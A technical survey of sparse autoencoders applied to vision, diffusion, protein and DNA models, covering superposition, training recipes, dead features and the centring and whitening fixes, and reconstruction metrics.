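# Sparse autoencoders on vision, diffusion and biological sequence models

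## The method, the models and the assumptions carried over from language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. At every layer, the larger model produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The SAE rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, the front of a car or the binding site of a protein. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks do what they do, and it became popular in 2023 and 2024 through studies of language models. Researchers have since trained SAEs on image encoders, text-to-image generators and models of protein and DNA sequences. They carried over a training recipe, a set of measures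 and many expectations from the work on text, and experiments are needed to determine how well these hold on other kinds of data.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Single neurons, each of which outputs one number, are often hard to interpret because they can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They found another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing.

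The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, but with some interference, because reading off one concept also picks up a little of every other concept that overlaps with it. This interference is rare if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

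Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed superposition in small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the inputs were dense, the network represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

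A two-concept example shows why the ReLU matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents two concepts in opposite directions along a single dimension, each present independently with probability $p$. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, which has probability $p^2$, and it recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

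All of this presupposes that concepts are directions to begin with. The linear representation hypothesis makes that claim, and Shi and colleagues write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly concept $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its direction. Elhage and colleagues had two main reasons to believe it. Word vectors support arithmetic of the kind "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", and a neuron in the next layer can read a direction in one step, which it could not do with a more tangled code. Superposition adds that there are more $w_j$ than dimensions. Polysemantic neurons on their own don't prove this: turn two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees and both neurons respond to both concepts, although nothing overlaps.

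### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Training starts with recordings. Researchers run the large model on a great many inputs and save the activation, the vector $x$ of $d$ numbers that the model holds at one layer and one position. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion such vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The encoder then turns each vector into $n$ strengths, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$:

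$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length one in the activation space. A feature is one entry of this dictionary, that is, the direction $v_i$ together with the strength $z_i$ at which it is active on a given input. The bias $b$ comes off before encoding and goes back on at the end, so that the features need only describe how an activation departs from a common centre. Training adjusts all the weights to make the loss small:

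$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Training uses no labels, and the loss does not depend on what the large model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues used this to argue that if changing a feature later has a sensible effect on the model's output, the effect is independent evidence that the feature is real.

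Recovering $n$ strengths from only $d$ numbers is impossible in general, but it becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero. Compressed sensing has relied on this for decades. Stronger recovery algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the plain one-pass encoder, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

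To work through the whole procedure by hand, suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has four features, with directions $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (-1,0)$, $v_3 = (0,1)$ and $v_4 = (0,-1)$, the same opposite pairs as in the toy network. Let $b = (1,2)$, let $b_{\text{enc}} = 0$ and let the encoder's rows equal the four directions. Subtracting $b$ from the activation $x = (4,2)$ gives $(3,0)$. Its dot products with the four directions are 3, −3, 0 and 0, and the ReLU leaves $z = (3,0,0,0)$, so one feature is active. The decoder returns $(1,2) + 3\,(1,0) = (4,2)$. For $x = (4,0)$, the centred vector is $(3,-2)$, the dot products are 3, −3, −2 and 2, and $z = (3,0,0,2)$. The decoder returns $(1,2) + (3,0) + (0,-2) = (4,0)$, so both reconstructions are exact.

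With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on this second activation is $0.1 \times (3+2) = 0.5$. Training can lower this slightly by making the encoder output 2.95 and 1.95 instead. The squared error rises to 0.005, but the penalty falls to 0.49, for a total of 0.495. This is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty is known for. The dictionary also misses the concepts behind $v_1$ and $v_2$ when they occur together at equal strength, because they cancel and no feature is active.

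The same arithmetic gives the standard way to edit a model. To change feature $i$ from strength $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the model runs, one replaces the activation by

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\, v_i.$$

Setting feature 4 to zero in the second example turns $(4,0)$ into $(4,2)$. Changing a model's output like this is called steering. The formula adds only the difference to the original activation, so the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays unchanged and does not confound the result.

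L0 is the average number of features active at one position, which is 1.5 for the two activations above. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the number of entries in the activation vector. It is 4/2 = 2 in the example above, and Bricken and colleagues used factors from 1 to 256. A dead feature is never active on any input.

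Later designs mostly keep the decoder and change how the SAE enforces sparsity. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list the five that matter here:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original, as above. It controls L0 only indirectly, through $\lambda$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. With $k = 1$, the second activation above would lose feature 4 and come back as $(4,2)$.
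- BatchTopK spends the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the strength is zero, and penalises L0 itself.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself. The early features then have to cover broad concepts without help from the specialised ones.

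None of these losses includes a term for meaning. Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if one can say when each feature is active, its downstream effects fit that description, and the features together account for a good part of what the layer does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 language-model studies, separates four questions: whether an SAE recovers the structure that is there, whether descriptions of its features predict anything, whether the model itself computes with those features, and whether they are useful for some task. A feature might predict a text's sentiment, or even steer it, without playing any part in how the model itself determines sentiment.

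### What a position is in each kind of model

An ordinary SAE processes one activation at a time. In a language model, that activation belongs to a token (a word or piece of a word), and the model usually outputs a probability for every possible next token. Other models differ in what an activation belongs to and in what they output.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus one for an extra position, the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image. It outputs these vectors, and a separate decoder turns them into a class label or a map that labels each pixel, for example as sand or grass. The two encoders that recur most often are CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues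 (2025) trained their SAEs on randomly sampled patches. Their dictionary for a CLIP model with vectors of length 768 had 24,576 features, an expansion factor of 32. Klotz and colleagues instead used one embedding per image, so in vision a "position" can be a patch or the entire image.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over successive denoising steps until an image is left. Each step outputs a correction to the noisy image. In most current systems that image is compressed, and another network expands it into pixels at the end. The older design, the U-Net, shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Along the way, transformer blocks let each grid cell use information from the other cells and, through cross-attention, from the words of the prompt. SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps, has eleven such blocks.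 In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the four blocks that most affect the picture. A position there is one cell of a 16 × 16 grid at one denoising step, and the activation is the change the block makes to that cell. Images for 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million activations per block. The newer design, the diffusion transformer, is used in FLUX. It keeps the grid of patches at a fixed size and passes it through a uniform stack of layers.

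Protein language models such as ESM-2 treat a protein as a sentence written in amino acids. Each position is one residue, meaning one amino acid in the chain. ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden residues, and it outputs a probability for each of the twenty standard amino acids at every position. One small version, ESM-2-8M, has six layers with 320 neurons each. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) expanded these to roughly 10,000 features per layer.

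DNA models use an alphabet of four letters, and each position in Evo 2 and HyenaDNA is a single base. DNA has no spaces or punctuation to mark where one meaningful unit ends and the next begins. Both models read the sequence in one direction and output a probability for each possible next base, much as a text model does with words. They rely heavily on long convolutions, which need less compute than attention on long inputs, and can process up to a million bases at once. HyenaDNA was trained on the human reference genome, and Evo 2 was trained on genomes from all domains of life.

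### From text to images, proteins and DNA

The methods are older than language models, and some were first used on images. In 1996, Olshausen and Field described natural images as sparse sums of learned patterns. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey learned image representations using autoencoders with a fixed number of active units, a design now called TopK.

The language-model work that started the current wave appeared within a few weeks in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) in September, noting that the method needs only unlabelled activations and far less computing than training the original model. Bricken and colleagues followed in October. The next year, researchers scaled up the method. Templeton and others at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré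 la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one of 16 million on GPT-4.

By 2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to more than language models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Gorton for the move to vision. In October 2024, Surkov and colleagues applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, in what they described as the first such study of a text-to-image diffusion model. Simon and Zou applied them to ESM-2 by the end of that year. Stevens and colleagues used SAEs to compare CLIP and DINOv2 in 2025, and the developers of Evo 2 trained an SAE on their own DNA model. In 2026, Shi and colleagues listed applications to brain recordings and fluid simulations.

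Researchers mostly kept the recipes developed for language models. Surkov and colleagues used TopK with an auxiliary loss to reduce dead features. Stevens and colleagues took the ReLU version and its preprocessing from Anthropic's work, and Simon and Zou used the same reconstruction formula as Bricken and colleagues.

### Eight assumptions

Researchers who adopted the recipes also adopted working assumptions, most of which nobody had stated as assumptions. Each seemed reasonable because of some practice or result from language models.

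1. A standard training recipe keeps features alive. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that sets dead features to work on the leftover error. In their largest dictionary 7% of features were dead, against up to 90% in runs without such measures.
2. Good reconstruction at low L0 means good features. The loss rewards these two things, and researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting one against the other.
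3. Each position carries its own readable content. The SAE gets a single vector without its neighbours, and in text the result usually reads as a remark about that token. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active.
4. A person or a language model can name a feature from its top examples. The usual practice is to collect the inputs on which the feature is most active and write down what they share. A language model can also predict from the description alone where the feature will be active, which yields an automated description score.
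5. Larger dictionaries give better features. The quality measures of Gao and colleagues generally improved with size. When Bricken and colleagues went from 512 to 4,096 features, one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three with distinct roles, and at 16,384 there were many more.
6. One dictionary per layer is enough. Researchers fit an SAE to a layer once and then apply it to every position of every input. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, follows this plan, with separate dictionaries for the different sites within a layer.
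7. Adding a feature produces the effect its name suggests. Bricken and colleagues held features at high values while their model wrote, the Arabic one among them, and the resulting text matched their reading of the features.
8. A concept is one direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and the decoder has it built in, since each feature gets exactly one $v_i$.

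## The same training recipe on every kind of model

Simon and colleagues tested whether a standard recipe keeps SAE features alive across different models. They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of 14 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Every SAE had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Only the learning rate varied. They tried several for each model and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active on 100,000 held-out positions.

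Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules. For every language model in the set, at least one run produced an SAE with no dead features. For many of the protein and vision models, most features were dead even in the best run. The kind of data can't fully explain this, because the rate also varied within single models. On ESM3, a protein model that handles both sequence and structure, the share of dead features fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

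Dead features reduce a dictionary's effective size. If 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, only 9,600 are usable, and these may again mix unrelated concepts.

### Features that are dead before training starts

Most of the features were already dead in the untrained SAE, although Simon and colleagues had first suspected that something in the activations slowly corrupted training.

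Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature whose encoder weight on that coordinate is +0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other coordinates can almost never outweigh these contributions, so the first feature is almost always active and the second almost never is.

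The general case works the same way. The biases start at zero, so feature $i$ initially computes the dot product of its encoder row $w_i$ with the activation $x$. Writing $\mu$ for the mean activation, this pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second, the signal, depends on the input. Let $\sigma$ be the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. The ratio

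$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

then measures how far the shifts outweigh the signals.

Each $w_i$ starts as a random direction of length one in $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Shifts therefore vary across features with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a typical feature's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26. A feature is dead through the ReLU if its shift is so negative that even the largest signal can't lift it above zero, that is, if the shift is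 below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The share of features this unlucky is

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the formula applies equally to AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and to the DNA model Evo 1, with 4,096.

In a TopK SAE a feature also has to be among the $k$ strongest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features win every time. The bar then sits at about $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations of the shifts, which is 2.42 for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$. A feature dies if its shift plus its largest signal stays below the bar:

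$$P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This second share includes the features that the ReLU already silences. The formulas give the following values for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$:

| $\gamma$ | Dead through the ReLU | Dead in total, with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.2% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 97.0% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% |
| limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% |

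At the limit, half of all features point away from the mean, and only the 64 best-aligned ones ever win.

Measurements on untrained SAEs of the same size agree well with the formula when $\gamma$ is high. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of features were dead on each. The fit is worse at layer 24, the standard ESM3 site, where $\gamma$ is about 8. Simon and colleagues report that 83% of features were dead for ESM3 before training, apparently at this layer, while the formula predicts 97%. They found that signals in the middle layers of ESM3 are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution, and that this keeps some features alive. At layer 29, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 for a normal distribution. But using 8.0 in the formula for $\gamma =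 8$ only lowers the prediction to 92%, so heavy tails probably don't explain the whole gap. The ReLU formula has smaller errors. The worst-fitting layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15, had 5 to 15% fewer dead features than it predicts.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues then computed $\gamma$ and the initial death rates for 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.82 for death through the ReLU and 0.89 for death through TopK, with nothing fitted to the data. This is strong evidence that $\gamma$ ranks layers roughly in order of their initial death rates. However, the 454 points are not independent, because many are layers of the same model. ESM3 contributes 47 of them and AlphaFold3 only one. The correlations are also for untrained SAEs, and training changes the death rates a lot.

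Simon and colleagues normalised each activation before computing $\gamma$, because vision transformers produce activations of very different lengths at different patches. Lengthening an activation multiplies every feature's initial pre-activation by the same number, which inflates $\sigma$ without changing which features rank highest. Without normalisation, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2, was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

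### Why training doesn't repair the worst cases

In principle an SAE can recover, because its bias $b$ can learn the mean and cancel the shifts. Simon and colleagues studied how fast this happens on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. (Their default SAE for these runs had 100 features and $k = 5$, so its ceiling is 95% dead and the table above doesn't apply to it.)

A dead feature receives no gradient, so its encoder weights don't change, and it can become active again only if something else does. Features that are dead because they fall outside the top $k$ recover fairly soon. The features in the top $k$ learn to reconstruct the mean, their activations then fall, and others enter the top $k$. At $\gamma = 20$ this took about 200,000 training steps. Features whose pre-activations are always negative can recover only if the bias changes. When Simon and colleagues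 froze the bias, these features never recovered.

The bias learns slowly because the gradient on an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient on the bias doesn't. When the mean is large, the features learn to reproduce it long before the bias does, which leaves little error to train the bias. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ around 20, it had covered about 90% after two million steps. At 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70% by then, and 75 to 90% of features were still dead. On three real models (AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5), the bias had covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps.

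$\gamma$ predicts how many features start dead, but recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same $\gamma$, but their mean activations have lengths of about 80,000 and 500, respectively. After equal training, the share of dead features had fallen from 98% to 83% for ESM3 but was still 98% for AlphaFold3. The headline comparison gives a much lower figure for AlphaFold3, 72%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but part of the reason may be that the headline runs were selected from several learning rates.

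AuxK, Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead features, has a limited effect because it also applies a ReLU, so features with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. It helps mainly by keeping live features from dying. When the winners' strengths fall, some live features drop below zero and die. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features dead through TopK fell by 79 percentage points during this phase, but the share dead through the ReLU rose by 76. AuxK gives a gradient to features near the threshold and keeps many of them above zero. At moderate $\gamma$, it reduced the final share of dead features on layer 24 of ESM3 from about 75% to about 25%. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, AuxK makes little difference because most of the ReLU-dead features were dead from the start.

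### Subtracting the mean

Starting the bias at the mean activation instead of zero centres every feature's initial pre-activations on zero. This mean-centring adds no computation at run time. Without any auxiliary loss, it reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3.

Bricken and colleagues had already started their bias at the activation mean, and Gao and colleagues had centred their activations, noting only that it helped training. Later recipes from Anthropic left out centring. On GPT-2 and similar text models, $\gamma$ is low and centring changes little, so it was easy to treat as optional. Researchers who applied a recipe without centring to protein models omitted a step that matters far more there.

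The choice of centre can also matter, because a few positions with enormous activations can pull the ordinary mean away from where most activations lie. Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. At layer 3 of DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead at the start without centring, 92% with the ordinary mean and none with the geometric median. At one layer of ModernBERT, a text model, the figures were 55%, 89% and 0%.

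Centring also improved what the surviving features captured. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 annotated concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot had at least one closely matching feature (F1 above 0.7), using layer 24 of ESM3 and $k = 16$:

| Dictionary size | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 features thus recovered more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. The formula may explain why size helped so little without centring. The predictions above apply to the smallest dictionary, because 16 active features out of 2,048 is the same proportion as 64 out of 8,192. If the dictionary grows while $k$ stays at 16, more features compete for the same 16 active places. At $\gamma = 8$, a dictionary four times the size should start with only about a quarter more live features.

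The count covers one layer of one model, and features of an earlier model, ESM2, had already matched all 187 concepts at least moderately well. But a second measure, the monosemanticity score, also favoured centring. This score rates how similar a feature's top inputs are to each other, and on ESM3 about twice as many centred features as uncentred ones scored above 0.5.

Features can still die later for other reasons. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of the features in a centred ReLU SAE that had started with none dead. On AlphaFold3 and Evo 1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features, but only because more than 640 were active at once instead of the intended 64.

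### Evo 1 and whitening

Evo 1, a predecessor of Evo 2, was the only model where centring failed at the middle layer. Centring reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of features were still dead after training.

This happens because the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they hold, and in Evo 1, 4 of the 4,096 hold 99% of it. A feature's pre-activation varies strongly only if its encoder row lines up with one of those four. The features that happen to line up have the highest pre-activations on nearly every input, so most of the others are never selected. Subtracting the mean from the activations doesn't change this.

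Whitening rotates the activations so that the coordinates are the principal components, then rescales each to the same variance. This gives every random encoder row an equal chance of activating, and no features are dead at initialization on Evo 1. As Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variances, the number of dead features fell steadily. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them still left 49% dead at initialization, because Evo 1's coordinates are strongly correlated.

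The first layers of some other models have a milder form of the same problem. The next table gives the share of features that are dead in untrained SAEs. For each model, it uses the layer with the most dead features after centring, so these are worst cases.

| Model | Kind of data | No preparation | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | text | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | text | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |
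| DINOv2-B | images | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B | images | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | image generation | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ESM2-650M | proteins | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ESM3 | proteins | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | protein structure | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |

Text models are not immune, then, although training usually revives their features.

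The drawback of whitening is that a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as any other when judging a reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that whitening on the text model Qwen-2.5-7B reduced the error outside the largest principal component by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its former value. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening only where the variance is concentrated in very few directions, by their measure fewer than about 2% of the model's dimensions.

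Delisle and Tan also found that a single component holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, yet GPT-2 has almost no dead features after training. A few positions with enormous activations probably produce most of that variance, and they can distort the measurement without determining which features activate at other positions. Simon and colleagues normalised every activation before measuring, which removes such differences in scale, and found GPT-2's variance spread over many directions.

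### Image generators

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, a separate group (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Over 99% of features were dead, with or without AuxK. Fewer than 1,000 features were live, but they still explained over 60% of the variance because a few dozen principal components held most of it. With whitening, under 30% of features were dead.

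Shabalin and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean and rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them, which worked about as well. In Evo 1, by contrast, rescaling alone left half the features dead. This may be because most of the variance in FLUX.1 lies along individual coordinates, which rescaling can even out. Since both of their treatments also removed the mean, the experiment can't separate the effect of a large mean from that of unequal variances. Shabalin and colleagues also trained on only 30 million activations, compared with about 410 million in Simon and colleagues' default runs, so slow recovery may have contributed to the 99%.

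Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*D-Scope*, 2026) tested the treatments separately. They trained 150 SAEs on two smaller diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three SAE designs and five ways of preparing the input or initialising the bias. They measured the share of the 18,432 features that were active in the last 256,000 training activations. Centring raised this share in every matched comparison. Two ways of rescaling the activations, with the bias initialised at zero, gave no consistent gain. At layer 14 of Nitro-1-PixArt, centring a TopK SAE raised the share from 65.5% to 95.5%. At layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, the share was 17.7% without centring, 35.0% when centring on the mean and 97.9% when centring on the geometric median.

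At layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, most features went unused even with centring. An uncentred TopK SAE explained 99.97% of the variance with 1.5% of its features, fewer than 300, and centring raised the share only to 7.4%. That would fit activations that vary in very few directions, as in Evo 1, but Xu and colleagues did not try whitening. JumpReLU SAEs used at most 24% of their features at any layer, even with centring. Each configuration had a single training run, so small differences between them could be noise, but the gains from centring were often far too large for that.

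### Why models differ in γ

Comparing finished models shows that $\gamma$ varies and what follows from it, but not why it varies. Simon and colleagues, whose models differ in architecture, training objective and training data all at once, leave the cause open. Earlier research traced outliers in large transformers to the choice of optimiser and details of the architecture, but it mostly concerned spikes at individual positions rather than coordinates that are large on every input.

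The initial death rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. In the first layer of ESM2, it rises from 82% to 92% to 98% as the model grows from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. In DINOv3, it is lower for the large model (75%) than for the small one (86%), and it is also lower for the larger model in ProGen2, a protein model family.

The inputs could matter as well, since both the mean and the spread depend on them. Simon and colleagues ran all their image models on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs of ten kinds of object. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports very different results for DINOv3. Of two SAEs trained on patches from different collections of bird photographs, one had no dead features and the other had a single dead feature. A third SAE, trained on the much broader ImageNet collection, had 55. These SAEs may differ from Simon and colleagues'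 in more than the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that SAEs trained on vision models don't always have many dead features.

SAEs on language models can also have many dead features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, varied the dictionary size and L0 of SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 15, between 0.07% and 61% of features were dead, depending on the setting, while at layer 23 the rate never exceeded 1.4%. They link dead features to activations that vary in few directions. Attention outputs vary in few directions, and SAEs trained on them had far more dead features than SAEs trained on the main activations. But layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective number of directions, 3,611 and 3,634, so something else must explain the difference between them. Dead features can also vary between parts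 of a diffusion model. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on two neighbouring blocks, and one had dead features while the other, trained for twice as many passes over the data, had none.

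## Reconstruction measurements

A dictionary with many live features can still describe the activations poorly. Researchers test this by comparing the reconstruction with the original activation, or by substituting the reconstruction into the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Studies of text models often report both measurements, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does. The direct comparison requires only activations, so it works for any network. The substitution test depends on the model's task, so researchers outside text have had to find alternatives to next-token loss.

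### Explained variance

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language-model study, computes explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e_1) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(e_d)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_1) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(x_d)}.$$

Here $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector, and each variance is computed over all positions. The score is 0 for an SAE that always returns the mean and 1 for a perfect one.

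Dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations removes their scale, which can differ even between layers of one model. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained SAEs on three layers of ESM-2-8M. The squared errors at layers 2 and 4 were 1.97 and 4.04, yet both SAEs explained 92% of the variance. Raw squared error, which *SAE-RNA* (2025) monitored for an RNA language model, is useful for following a training run but not for comparing models.

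*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, dividing the squared error itself by the variance. This penalises a reconstruction that is off by the same amount on every input, an error the formula above does not count. The two versions agree only if the reconstructions have the same average as the activations.

A more serious problem is that the score weights each direction by its variance. In GPT-2's middle layer, where one component holds 97% of the variance, an SAE could score 97% by capturing only that component. Preprocessing also changes the weights. Stevens and colleagues scaled every activation to length one before training so that all patches counted about equally, whereas a few very long activations can dominate the raw data. A high score also doesn't make features interpretable. The features in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu,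 Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) explained 89% to 99% of the variance in three image encoders but scored poorly on interpretability.

### Loss recovered and its substitutes

For a text model, the second test compares three values of the next-token loss: the model's normal loss, the loss with the reconstruction substituted, and the loss with zeros substituted. The usual summary is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}.$$

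This percentage depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report a clear example in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, although they don't remark on it. At one site in CLIP's first layer, an SAE raised the loss from 3.41 to 3.50, while zeros raised it to 4.34, so the SAE recovered 90%. At the same site one layer later, an SAE raised the loss from 3.41 to 4.52, while zeros raised it to 16.3. This SAE recovered 91%, even though it increased the loss by about twelve times as much as the first.

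Reconstruction measurements for protein language models are the most similar to those for text models. *ProtSAE* (2025) reports loss recovered for protein models much as studies of text models do. The natural test for ESM-2 is its loss on masked residues, which it was trained to predict. ESM-2 also outputs probabilities for visible residues, but a test on those is easier to pass because the model can largely copy its input.

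DNA models predict the next base, so the measure used for text models applies directly, but the loss has a much narrower range. Random guessing among four bases gives a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$, compared with $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ for GPT-2's vocabulary, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss is far more serious for DNA. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) instead evaluates its HyenaDNA features by matching them to annotated binding sites.

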